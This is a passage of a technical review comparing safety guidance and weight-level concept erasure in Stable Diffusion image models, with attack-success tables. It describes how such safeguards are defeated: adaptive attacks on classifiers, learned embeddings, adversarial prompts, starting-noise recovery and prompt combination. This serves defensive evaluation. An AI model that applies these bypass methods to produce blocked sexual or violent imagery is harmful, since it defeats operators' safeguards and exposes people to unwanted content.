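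These rates include prompts that needed no attack. On sexual content, ESD failed on 20.4% of the original prompts. Adding random words, with 40 attempts allowed, raised this to 57.8%, and optimisation raised it by about 18 more points, to 76.1%. The rest of the 76.1% comes from the defence's ordinary failures and from repeated attempts.

The studies are also hard to combine because they count different sets of prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran Chin and colleagues' attack against SLD-Max and reported a 77.5% success rate for sexual content, about twice the rates that Chin and colleagues had measured. At least part of the gap arises because Chin and colleagues excluded every prompt that SLD failed to block even without the attack.

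### Why the rankings disagree

A fixed-prompt test measures how often a defence fails on a particular list of prompts, whereas an adaptive attack searches for any input that makes it fail. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts that ask for a parachute, and one defence fails on 300 of them while another fails on only 10. A fixed test uses 20 of the 1,000 prompts, including one on which the first defence fails and five on which the second fails. The first defence has a failure rate of 5% on this test and the second 25%, although the first fails on thirty times as many prompts overall.

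The first defence does better on the fixed test, but an adaptive attacker who can try only a few prompts will probably break it and miss the second's weak points. With unlimited attempts, the attacker breaks both. All three results are correct because each test measures something different. The fixed test estimates the risk from people who copy its list of prompts, and the limited attack estimates the risk from people with little time or few queries. Only the unlimited attack tests whether a working input exists.

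How much a fixed list of prompts overlaps with a defence's weak points depends on where the prompts came from. When Chin and colleagues reused the new texts they had found against ESD, 94.9% also worked against SLD-Max, but only 17.8% of those found against SLD-Max worked against ESD. A list made from the first group would make the two defences look almost equally weak, while a list made from the second would make ESD look strong. The rates differ partly because ESD had blocked at least 157 prompts that SLD-Max had not, so some of the texts that transferred to SLD-Max started from requests that it already failed to block.

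The measured failure rate also depends on the number of images generated per prompt. If each image independently had a 42.1% chance of showing the concept, at least one of three would show it about 81% of the time. The same defence and prompts could thus have a failure rate of 42% in a study that generates one image per prompt and 81% in a study that generates three and counts a failure if any of them shows the concept. Images from the same prompt aren't independent, so the increase would usually be smaller.

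Developers can also improve their results on a known list of prompts without removing many weak points. Chin and colleagues added the prompts they had found to the description in the negative prompt, then repeated their attack. When the attack inserted words and included the guidance in its search, the failure rate fell by half, from 20.4% to 10.1%. When the search left out the guidance, which had been the stronger attack, the rate fell only from 32.5% to 23.4%. The repair helped in both cases but looked much more effective against the weaker attack.

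### A defence tested by its own developers

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested their defence, *SafeGuider*, with an adaptive attack. SafeGuider works on the encoded prompt before the image model starts and, despite its name, adds no guidance term to the noise prediction. Stable Diffusion's text encoder ends each prompt with a marker, and the vector at that position summarises the whole text. SafeGuider passes this vector to a small neural network, which classifies the prompt as safe or unsafe. If the network labels the prompt unsafe, SafeGuider looks for words to remove so that the rest passes the classifier and keeps as much of the harmless meaning as possible.

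SafeGuider's classifier did extremely well on prompts from earlier attacks, missing 0.46% of a set made with Chin and colleagues' method and practically none of the Ring-A-Bell prompts for sexual content. On the same two sets, Qi and colleagues measured attack success rates of 91.3% and 81.2% against SLD-Max, and 77.9% and 84.8% against ESD. These comparisons somewhat favour SafeGuider, because an attack on it counted as a success if the prompt passed the classifier, while an attack on the other two had to produce an unsafe image. The tests also used fixed prompts, and ESD did better than SLD-Max on the first set but worse on the second.

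For the adaptive test, the attacker knew how the defence worked and could calculate gradients through it. The attack combined two losses:

$$L = (1 - \delta)\,L_{\text{image}} + \delta\,L_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first loss is low when the prompt is expected to produce harmful content, and the second is low when SafeGuider's classifier considers the prompt safe. The weight $\delta$ balances the two. Qi and colleagues measured success as the share of all prompts that passed the classifier and then produced harmful images.

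The highest combined rate was 1.84%, at an intermediate weight. The same prompts succeeded 87.2% of the time against Stable Diffusion 1.4 without SafeGuider, and 0.46% of the time against SafeGuider before adaptation. These percentages are consistent with a set of 218 prompts, which would mean the adaptive attack raised the number of successes from one to four. When the attack aimed only at passing the classifier, 7.34% of the prompts passed, but only 13.33% of those produced harmful images, for a combined rate of 0.98%.

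Qi and colleagues explain this as a conflict between the attacker's two goals. The image model needs harmful meaning in the encoded text to draw a harmful picture, and the classifier detects that same meaning. A prompt that loses enough of it to pass will therefore usually produce a harmless image. The argument is plausible, and the low share of passing prompts that produced harmful images supports it. If it is right, SafeGuider has an advantage over SLD, because expressing the concept more strongly helps an attacker overcome SLD's safety term but should make the prompt easier for SafeGuider to catch.

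The classifier reads only a single summary vector, while the image model's cross-attention layers read the vectors for all 77 positions in the text. Qi and colleagues found that they could pass the classifier by replacing the summary vector of a harmful prompt with that of a harmless one. They set this result aside because no text prompt corresponds to the altered encoding. That is reasonable for a service that accepts only text, but not for one that accepts encodings directly. Their adaptive tests also don't cover the intermediate case of a learned embedding that goes through the text encoder like any other word. The swap shows that the conflict between passing the classifier and producing a harmful image depends on how the encoder relates the summary vector to the rest of the text, and an attacker might find texts for which that relation is weak.

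The 7.34% success rate also gives reason to doubt the strength of the attack. SafeGuider's classifier accepted 99.85% of ordinary COCO captions, so a search that only had to pass the classifier could have succeeded by turning a prompt into almost any of them. Either the search had to stay close to the original prompt, or it was too weak to find solutions that certainly existed. If it was too weak, it could also have missed prompts that satisfy both goals, and 1.84% would be a poor estimate of what a better attack could achieve.

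Qi and colleagues attacked their own defence, SafeGuider, with full knowledge of it, which is more than many developers do. But the developers of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had also tried adaptive attacks. A developer's own adaptive test can therefore miss a working attack, because the developer has little incentive to continue after a good result or because the assumptions behind the defence also shape the attack. Those thirteen defences weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how likely SafeGuider is to fail in the same way.

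An independent tester could first check that the search can pass the classifier almost every time when that is its only goal. A low combined rate would be good evidence that the goals conflict only if the search passes this check. The tester could also use several search methods, since changing the method alone changed the ranking in Hsu and colleagues' study. If the protected service accepts learned embeddings, the tester could try those too.

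## Whether guidance is weaker than erasing a concept from the weights

Researchers who edit a model's weights often justify the effort by pointing to a weakness of guidance. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), which proposes such an edit, objects that methods acting only during generation don't permanently remove knowledge from the parameters and are vulnerable to adversarial bypass. Written out in steps, the argument is:

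1. Guidance leaves the concept in the weights.
2. Weight-level erasure removes the concept from the weights.
3. An attacker can therefore recover more from a guided model than from an edited one.

Guidance leaves the concept in the weights, because neither SLD nor a negative prompt changes them. It is much less clear that editing the weights removes the concept. The claim that guidance is easier to attack than an edit also needs its own evidence, since an edit could leave the concept in place and still be harder to get around.

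### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

If an edited model draws a landscape when asked for a dog, it may have lost its knowledge of dogs, or only the connection between dogs and the word. The picture doesn't show which, because even an unedited model draws something coherent when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of erasure. "Guidance-based avoidance" redirects the model when it receives the concept's name, but may leave the underlying knowledge intact. "Destruction-based removal" makes the model unlikely to produce pictures of the concept whatever the input.

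Lu and colleagues explain the difference in words, but Bayes' rule makes it more precise. For a given input $y$, the probability of a picture $x$ is

$$P(x \mid y) \propto P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw the picture without any prompt, and $P(y \mid x)$ is how strongly it associates the picture with the input. Avoidance lowers $P(y \mid x)$ for pictures of dogs and the word "dog", but the model may still strongly associate a learned embedding with the same pictures. Destruction lowers $P(x)$ for every picture of a dog, which makes all inputs less effective at producing one.

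Despite its name, "guidance-based avoidance" describes models with edited weights, in which training has changed how a prompt steers the image. Lu and colleagues didn't test SLD or the negative prompt, so their results for avoidance don't cover safety guidance.

They tested seven ways of editing Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten everyday objects and three art styles. Three of the edits are Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and two variants of Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD): ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains other layers of the denoising network. The remaining four are:

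- Task vectors, which first train the model to draw the concept better and then subtract the resulting change from the original weights
- Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse, so that the model gets worse at predicting the noise in pictures of the concept
- RECE, which edits the cross-attention weights repeatedly, each time removing further embeddings that would bring the concept back
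- STEREO, which searches for adversarial prompts and then trains the model to resist them

The research team included developers of ESD, UCE and task vectors, as well as three of the researchers behind concept inversion. This makes the team's poor results for ESD and UCE more credible than if a rival group had reported them, but its good results for task vectors call for a little more caution.

### What the probes recovered

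Lu and colleagues call their tests probes. Two of them were textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, the word search by Zhang and colleagues. In a third, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited model finished the picture. A fourth added extra noise during generation, repeated this several times and kept the image that best matched the concept.

The table shows the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the recognition rate for concepts that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. For the unedited model, the recognition rate was about 78%.

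| Method | Concept's name | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completed image | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
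| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven edits look successful when the prompt names the concept. Under textual inversion, however, UCE and ESD-x returned almost to the level of the unedited model, so the claim that editing removes the concept is false for these two, or at least very hard to defend. Task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent stayed below 7% under the same attack.

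Textual inversion recovered the most overall, but another probe recovered more for four of the seven edits. The clearest example is STEREO, which seemed to have destroyed the concept when the attack searched for embeddings. When given partly generated pictures, however, the edited model completed more than a fifth of them recognisably.

The starting pictures alone probably don't explain STEREO's 21.2%, although they may already have contained the concept because the original model had settled their composition. Gradient ascent offers a rough comparison because it worked from pictures started in the same way and damaged unrelated concepts about as much as STEREO did. The classifier recognised the concept in only 3.2% of its finished images. After only 5 steps by the original model, STEREO's rate was 3.2%, while UCE's was already 42.7%.

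The results with extra noise show that some edits fail even when no one searches for an input that defeats them. With a deterministic sampler, ESD and UCE almost never produced the concept. With a standard sampler that adds randomness at each step, recognition was about 13% for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x, even before Lu and colleagues increased the noise. Some users could see the concept return just by choosing another common sampler. The risk per image would be lower than these figures if the researchers picked the best of several images here, as they did with extra noise.

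Another test, inpainting, is much less informative. Lu and colleagues covered the centre of a picture of the concept and had each edited model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, but it was given the whole picture, and the covered square made up 19% of it. Even if a model filled the gap with a plain wall, the classifier might still recognise the concept from the surroundings. CLIP scores for the filled square alone are more useful. They ranged from 22.7 for STEREO to 26.9 for UCE, compared with 29.5 for the unedited model, which suggests that the edited models differed from one another but restored less of the concept than the recognition rates imply.

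Lu and colleagues also gradually increased the strength of each edit and observed what replaced the concept. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while the ESD variants produced varied images, closer to what the model generates without a prompt. This fits the distinction between destruction and avoidance, though the researchers acknowledge that a model that avoids the concept can also produce a consistent substitute. Destruction and avoidance seem better understood as two extremes than as separate categories, since ESD-u falls between them and STEREO's position depends on the probe.

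### Other evidence that edited models retain concepts

Petsiuk and Saenko, in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* (2024), found that users with no access to an edited model's weights could still make it produce erased concepts. They could do this by combining the guidance from several prompts in a single image, which some commercial services allow. In tests on everyday objects and two recognisable characters, this made the models reproduce erased concepts many times more often. Training one of the edits, Ablating Concepts, for twice as long made it harder to circumvent, but erased concepts could still be recovered.

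Their explanation is that the edits are local. Let $g^*(c)$ be the shift that a text $c$ causes in the original model's noise prediction, and let $y_0$ be the shift that the edit substitutes for the erased concept. They model the edited shift as a mixture:

$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + (1 - \lambda(c))\,g^*(c)$$

$\lambda(c)$ measures how much the edit affects the text $c$. It is close to 1 at the concept's name, and Petsiuk and Saenko assume it falls exponentially with distance from the name. If $\lambda$ were 0.3 for a more distant text that still involves the concept, 70% of the original shift would remain.

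They infer this pattern from the edits' training objectives, most of which target only the concept's name and perhaps a few neighbours. The successful attacks are consistent with the pattern but don't measure $\lambda$ directly. If the inference is right, a thorough edit has to change the model's response to many texts, not only those near the name.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* approaches retention through the starting noise, as described earlier, and its coverage is unusually broad: nine erasure methods and six concepts, although not every method on every concept. The nine include AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training to resist prompt attacks. To judge whether the recovered noise is plausible, the study calculates a relative distance:

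$$d = \frac{D(\text{erased concept},\ \text{random noise})}{D(\text{reference images},\ \text{random noise})}$$

Each $D$ compares the likelihood of the recovered noise with that of ordinary random noise. A value near 1 means noise for the erased concept is about as plausible as noise for unrelated photographs. A successful erasure should give a high value, such as the 43 scored by a hypothetical model in the paper.

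The highest score for any real method was 2.49, when ESD was used to erase parachutes. The measure appears to square distances, which exaggerates the difference. In the paper's illustration of a score of 2.49, the erased concept's noise is only about 1.6 times as far from random noise as the reference noise is. Many edited models scored about the same as the unedited original.

To check whether the method could reconstruct any picture at all, the researchers cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and looked for noise that would reproduce the result. The edited model reconstructed it poorly, with a signal-to-noise score of 15 decibels compared with 25 or more for typical pictures of erased concepts, and the noise was less likely. The method therefore distinguishes to some extent between familiar and unfamiliar pictures. But the edited model could roughly reproduce even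 the shuffled picture, so a single successful reconstruction doesn't prove that the model retained knowledge of a concept.

*M-ErasureBench* compares several kinds of input on the same edited models. It tests ESD, UCE and Receler on ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Receler adds a small trained module and uses adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector found the erased object.

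| Input | No safeguard | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompt | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise recovered with the original model | – | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise recovered with the edited model | – | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

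In Receler's results, adversarial prompts were no better than ordinary ones at bringing back the erased object, but embeddings learned on the edited model brought it back in more than half of the images.

The last two rows are less conclusive because they come from generation with an empty prompt. UCE mainly changes how the network responds to particular words, so without a prompt the edited model should behave much like the original, and rates near 95% are unsurprising. The embedding results are stronger evidence that the model retains the concept, because an embedding can carry far less of the original picture than starting noise can.

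Even newer edits may leave a concept in the model. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) gives an example in which robust methods for erasing golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked adversarial text, but a test that bypassed the text still detected the visual features of golf balls. Erasing a concept from the weights is therefore better understood as making it harder to produce than as removing it, and how much harder depends on the edit. The weak edits in common use leave most of the concept in place, while gradient ascent came closest to removing it in Lu and colleagues' tests.

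### The cost of thorough erasure

The edits that best resisted textual inversion also did the most damage to other concepts. Lu and colleagues prompted each edited model for the twelve concepts it hadn't erased. Recognition fell from roughly 78% to 75.0% for UCE, 60.4% for task vectors, and about 52% for STEREO and gradient ascent. An operator who used gradient ascent to erase churches might therefore also lose about a third of the recognisable pictures of parachutes and garbage trucks.

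This damage complicates the evidence for removal, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly. A rough correction is to divide the recovery rate under textual inversion by the recognition rate for unrelated concepts. The result is about 95% for UCE, 92% for ESD-x, 81% for RECE and 45% for ESD-u, but only 12% for STEREO, 10% for task vectors and 1% for gradient ascent. General damage therefore explains only a small part of the low recovery rates, and the three most resistant edits affected the target far more than they affected other concepts.

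*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) attributes the trade-off in concept erasure to entanglement, meaning that related concepts share internal representations. If an edit targets only the word "horse", the model can still generate horses when the context suggests them. A broader edit changes the shared representations and so harms related concepts. This agrees with Petsiuk and Saenko's account, in which the concept remains recoverable because the edit is narrow.

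However, some methods damage unrelated concepts less than others for similar or better resistance. ESD-u allowed less than half as much recovery as ESD-x under textual inversion, with almost the same recognition of unrelated concepts (70.4% compared with 71.3%). STEREO and task vectors had nearly equal recovery rates under that attack, but task vectors did less damage. So a better edit can sometimes improve resistance with little additional damage. *AEGIS* (2026) claims to do this by using an adversarial search to choose the erasure target. It reports markedly lower attack success rates than advanced rivals, with equal or better image quality. These results come from the developers' own evaluation, and the previous section gave reasons to wait for independent attacks.

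Guidance has no automatic advantage here either. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, some methods that act during generation erase a concept strongly but considerably damage related ones, while others preserve related concepts well but let some of the unwanted concept through. SLD's settings cover a similar range, from Weak, which changes little, to Max, which can replace the whole scene. But an operator can change SLD's strength for each request, whereas damage from an edit to the weights affects every user of that model.

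### Whether attackers recover more from guided models

Pham and colleagues offer the most direct comparison because they attacked both guidance and weight edits with related methods on the same base model. Recovery of everyday objects was higher under guidance (79.5% for SLD-Medium) than after an edit (at most 60.1%), which supports the conclusion that guidance is weaker against attack.

Results for individual objects sometimes differed from the averages. After the attack, SLD had higher recognition than every edited model for only six of the ten objects. Churches were recognised more often in images from ESD (87.4%), UCE (82.2%) and Ablating Concepts (72.6%) than in those from SLD (72.0%). French horns were recognised slightly more often with UCE than with SLD, and gas pumps more often with Forget-Me-Not.

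Much of SLD's final disadvantage against UCE and ESD was present before the attack. The attack raised SLD's average recognition by 56.5 percentage points, the same as UCE's and slightly less than ESD's 59.9. These similar increases don't show that the three are equally resistant, because SLD had already reached the level of the undefended model and had little room to rise further.

The celebrity results only partly support the claim that guidance is weaker. After the attack, recognition averaged 62.7% for the five edited models and 72.8% for the two guidance methods, a gap of 10 points compared with 28 for objects. Ablating Concepts also allowed more recovery than either form of guidance. This small test doesn't support a general rule that guidance is easier to defeat.

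The attacks also had different budgets and goals. For objects, the search against SLD used a quarter as many example images per step as the searches against edited models. The attack on SLD could also make several updates for each image, so the total effort is hard to compare. A larger budget might have raised recovery from either kind of defence.

The difference in the attacks' goals may matter more. The attack on guidance could directly target the undefended model's prediction, while the attack on edited weights learned only from example pictures. If the original model is public, an attacker could also target its predictions when attacking an edited copy. Pham and colleagues' figures for edited models may therefore be too low for a fair comparison with guidance.

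Results for the same edit also vary between studies. Under textual inversion, recognition for ESD-u was 60.1% in Pham and colleagues' test of objects but 31.8% in Lu and colleagues' test. For UCE, it was 59.4% and 71.2%. The two edits therefore performed about equally in the first study, while ESD-u did far better in the second. The studies differed somewhat in the concepts they tested and in how the edited models were trained, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap.

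Pham and colleagues tested SLD and Lu and colleagues tested the strongest edits, but neither group tested both, so the most important comparison is missing. The recovery rate for SLD-Medium in the first study is more than 70 percentage points higher than the rates for STEREO and gradient ascent in the second. That gap is much larger than the differences between the two studies' results for ESD-u and UCE, so thorough edits probably resist learned embeddings better than SLD-Medium does.

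It is too early to extend this conclusion to SLD's Max setting, which has no reported recovery rate for objects, or to an attack designed specifically against STEREO. A fair test would give attackers equal time on both kinds of defence and compare settings that do similar damage to unrelated images.

### An attacker who controls the software

Guidance is clearly weaker than even an imperfect edit against an attacker who runs the model on their own computer and can leave the guidance out, as long as the edited model is the only version available. An edited model at least forces the attacker to search for an input, look for suitable starting noise or retrain the weights.

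That extra work may be small. *M-ErasureBench* cites a 2025 study by George and colleagues, who revived erased concepts by training edited models further on a few examples. Resistance to embeddings is therefore little evidence of resistance to an attacker who can also change the weights. It matters more against people who don't know how to retrain a model, or who download a finished embedding from someone else.

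Erasure has a mostly theoretical advantage over guidance when people run Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in most of these experiments, on their own computers, because the unedited weights are public. The advantage becomes real when a developer edits a new model before releasing it and keeps the original weights private. The thoroughness of the edit then matters a good deal, because the developer can't correct copies that people have already downloaded.

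### An attacker who only sends prompts

An attacker limited to text prompts can use knowledge left in the model only if some prompt can recover it, and prompts sometimes succeed much less often than learned embeddings. RECE allowed 58.2% recovery with learned embeddings but only 7.2% with adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk. Receler allowed 56.0% with learned embeddings and 14.8% with adversarial prompts. A concept's presence in the weights is therefore poor evidence that a text prompt will recover it.

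The same point weakens the argument against guidance. SLD keeps all of the model's knowledge, but an operator can't tell from that alone how often users will get past it with prompts. Finding out requires comparing the defences on actual prompts, and the results depend on the content and the type of attack.

When the prompt simply named an object, the weight edits in Pham and colleagues' tests worked better than guidance. Average recognition of the object was more than twice as high under either guidance method as after any edit. For celebrities, SLD-Medium did about as well as Selective Amnesia. Against the adversarial text prompts discussed in the previous section, ESD usually did better than SLD-Max on sexual content, but SLD-Max did better on violence.

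Those comparisons mostly used older edits. Receler and STEREO had low failure rates when *M-ErasureBench* and Lu and colleagues tested them with adversarial text, but neither study tested SLD the same way. A carefully trained edit may well be the better choice for a text-only service that needs to block a few named objects. For a broad category such as violence, which has no single name to erase, the evidence gives no reason to think editing is stronger.

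If a service accepts learned embeddings, keeping an edited model private gives some protection that guidance on a public model lacks, because the attacker has to learn the embeddings on the original model. In *M-ErasureBench*, withholding the edited weights reduced recovery of the erased concept from 91.1% to 41.2% for ESD and from 90.4% to 35.7% for UCE. But a variant of the attack that also didn't use the edited weights raised the rates to 74.0% and 54.2%.

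Services that let users combine several prompts in one image are a harder case for both defences. Petsiuk and Saenko showed that this feature can bring erased concepts back from edited models. They left SLD out of their experiments because they thought it was obvious that a user with this kind of access could disable or cancel the safety term. Someone running the software could certainly do so. On a hosted service, a user could only try to outweigh a term that the operator still applies, and the operator could limit how strongly users' prompts count. These experiments did not measure how well such a limit would work.

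## How guidance methods have been redesigned

SLD uses a rough threshold test to decide where to correct, starts correcting after a fixed number of steps, and steers away from a single text description. Researchers have since replaced each of these parts. They report that the newer methods block far more adversarial prompts than SLD does, but nearly all of their figures come from prompts that nobody had optimised against the new method.

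### Strength and timing

A negative prompt reverses the pull towards a concept. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* identifies a flaw in this method, which is that it pushes hardest on pictures that have nothing to do with the concept. This happens because the original pull is stronger the less a picture resembles the concept, as there is more to change.

Dynamic negative guidance (DNG) instead ties the strength to $p$, a running estimate of the probability that the picture will show the unwanted concept:

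$$\lambda_t = \lambda_0\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $p = 1\%$ the strength is about a hundredth of the base value $\lambda_0$, at 50% it equals $\lambda_0$, and at 90% it is nine times $\lambda_0$. DNG estimates $p$ without a separate classifier. At each step, it checks whether the new latent is closer to where the concept's prediction or the ordinary prediction would have led, and adjusts $p$ accordingly.

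In one test, where the prompt asked for an English breakfast and the negative prompt was "egg", DNG and an ordinary negative prompt both removed the egg. When the negative prompt was an irrelevant skyline, DNG left the picture almost unchanged, while the ordinary method altered details such as a teacup. The test used only five prompts and did not use a classifier to measure how often the unwanted objects were removed. DNG also did better than SLD and the ordinary negative prompt at removing single classes from the output of a model that generates small everyday images.

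In *Concept Removal Guidance*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026) later tested DNG on adversarial prompts while developing a rival method. They argue that its guidance stays too weak in text-to-image models because $p$ rarely gets close to 1, since "everything except an egg" isn't a well-defined class. Raising $\lambda_0$ tenfold didn't help. Making $p$ respond faster to the evidence helped, but also damaged harmless images.

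Their own method, Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), scores how strongly the concept is present. At each step it compares two distances:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) \rVert^2$$

The score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the unprompted one and close to the concept's. CRG multiplies this difference by $h/2$, where $h$ is a constant, and adds an average over earlier steps to get the total score $C$. If $C$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, CRG corrects the prompt's prediction along the concept direction $d$:

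$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \lambda_0\,\frac{C - \tau}{h\,\lVert d \rVert^2}\,d$$

With $\lambda_0 = 1$, this is the smallest change that brings the score down to the threshold. Choi and colleagues found that a larger value, 1.8 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, removed the concept more reliably.

SLD's threshold test treats an element differently when every sign is reversed. CRG avoids this defect by using squared distances, which don't depend on the sign. CRG also applies one correction strength to the whole latent, whereas SLD sets it separately for each element.

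The formula also suggests that CRG would resist the overshoot that counteracts SLD. (This derivation isn't in the paper.) Suppose a learned embedding shifts the prediction by $k$ times the concept direction, and leave aside earlier steps and the threshold. The current score is then $\frac{h}{2}(2k-1)\lVert d \rVert^2$, and the shift that remains after correction is

$$k - \lambda_0\left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

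With $\lambda_0 = 1$, the remaining shift is 0.5 however far the embedding overshoots. With $\lambda_0 = 1.8$, an ordinary embedding ($k = 1$) keeps a shift of 0.1, while one with $k = 1.87$, enough to cancel a negative prompt, has a shift of about −0.6, past the unprompted prediction. Pushing harder in the concept direction at this setting therefore moves the prediction away from the concept. To produce the concept, an attacker would need changes that lie mostly outside that direction, and the algebra doesn't show whether an embedding can make them.

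Choi and colleagues tested CRG on four collections of adversarial prompts for sexual content. Three came from the text attacks already described: Ring-A-Bell, the method of Chin and colleagues, and UnlearnDiffAtk. The fourth, MMA-Diffusion, contains prompts that avoid explicit wording. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its last column is the FID between each method's images and the original model's on harmless captions, so lower values mean smaller changes.

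| Defence | Ring-A-Bell | Chin and colleagues' method | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | Change to harmless images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 92.6 | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | – |
| SLD-Max | 78.9 | 78.8 | 50.7 | 88.5 | 62.6 |
| Negative prompt | 21.1 | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| DNG | 22.1 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 56.0 |
| CRG | 1.1 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 36.1 |
| ESD | 2.1 | 15.2 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
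| RECE | 8.4 | 37.7 | 15.5 | 69.5 | 58.4 |

CRG had the lowest rate on three of the four collections and changed harmless images least. DNG had a lower rate than CRG on MMA-Diffusion. A more responsive version of DNG, not shown in the table, had an even lower rate there, 7.9%, but changed harmless images slightly more. CRG increased generation time by half, from 3.2 to 4.8 seconds per image.

CRG also worked on art styles. Thirty people saw generated pictures and chose the artist from five options. When the prompt asked for Van Gogh's style, they picked him for 84% of the undefended model's pictures but only 26% of CRG's, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. They recognised the other four artists as often with CRG as without it.

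Researchers disagree about when the correction should start. SLD delays it to preserve the composition, and DNG starts with a weak correction because noise makes the concept hard to detect. *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026) concludes from tests on several safety tasks that negative guidance has to act in the early stages to succeed. SGF steers generation away from a set of unsafe examples, measuring closeness with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two sets of samples.

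The DNG experiments fit both views, since they found that the sooner guidance became active, the more the picture changed.

### Changing what the guidance steers away from

SAFREE, which Yoon and colleagues published in 2025, acts mainly on the encoded prompt. It treats a list of unwanted phrases as directions that span a region of the embedding space, and removes the part of the prompt that lies in that region. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, this projection turns a prompt vector $p$ into

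$$p' = p - (p \cdot u)\,u$$

If $p$ is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), removing the part of $p$ that lies along that direction leaves (0, 4). SAFREE does this only for words whose embeddings are close to the unwanted region, and it adjusts the strength of the filtering during generation.

A projection can't remove what lies outside the region it targets. In *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, most of the learned embeddings for Van Gogh's style were roughly at right angles to the embedding of his name, so projecting out the name would leave them nearly intact. The comparison with SAFREE is imperfect because SAFREE uses several phrases and filters the encoded text, but it gives a reason to test SAFREE with learned embeddings as well as words. Even against text prompts, SAFREE failed on 50.5% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts and 61.1% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts in Choi and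 colleagues' comparison.

*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also changes the text embedding, but bases the change on the image being generated instead of a list of phrases. At each step, the program predicts the finished image, a safety function rates it, and the program moves the embedding towards a safer rating. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the method did better than SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell, with a failure rate of 32.6%, and about as well on MMA-Diffusion, with 58.4%.

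A text description can also miss what an operator wants to exclude. In *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) replace the description with a set of images. To keep bicycles out of street scenes, an operator would supply photographs of bicycles, and the sampler would steer away from them. This suits content that is hard to describe, such as a particular private photograph. The protection presumably depends on how well the images cover the concept, since a folding bicycle may look quite unlike any bicycle in the set.

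### Several unwanted categories at once

Most operators want to exclude more than one kind of content, and SLD's default description lists 20 terms. *When Safety Collides* shows that combining categories can seriously weaken the guidance, because each category has its own direction and the directions partly cancel each other out.

Suppose one category's correction is (1, 0) and another's is (−0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. Their average is (0.2, 0.4), which keeps only a fifth of the first correction along its original direction. SLD's text encoder reads the whole list as one description rather than averaging separate corrections, but the effect appears to be similar.

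The researchers generated images from 500 prompts for sexual content and 500 for violence, and varied only the description given to SLD. The table shows the percentage of harmful images.

| Description given to SLD | Stable Diffusion 1.5, sexual content | Stable Diffusion 1.5, violence | Stable Diffusion 3, sexual content | Stable Diffusion 3, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 67.2 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
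| Matching category only | 3.2 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 22.8 |
| Hate only | 72.4 | 34.6 | 50.2 | 30.4 |
| All categories | 48.8 | 13.6 | 18.2 | 24.0 |

SLD removed nearly all the sexual content on the older model when it was given the matching description, but almost half the images remained harmful with the default list. Steering away from "hate" alone slightly raised the rate of harmful images. SAFREE had the same problem, with a harmful-image rate of 32.6% when it used the matching category and 63.0% when it used all of them. On Stable Diffusion 3, using all the categories made the methods less effective by a smaller amount, and the difference was close to zero for violence.

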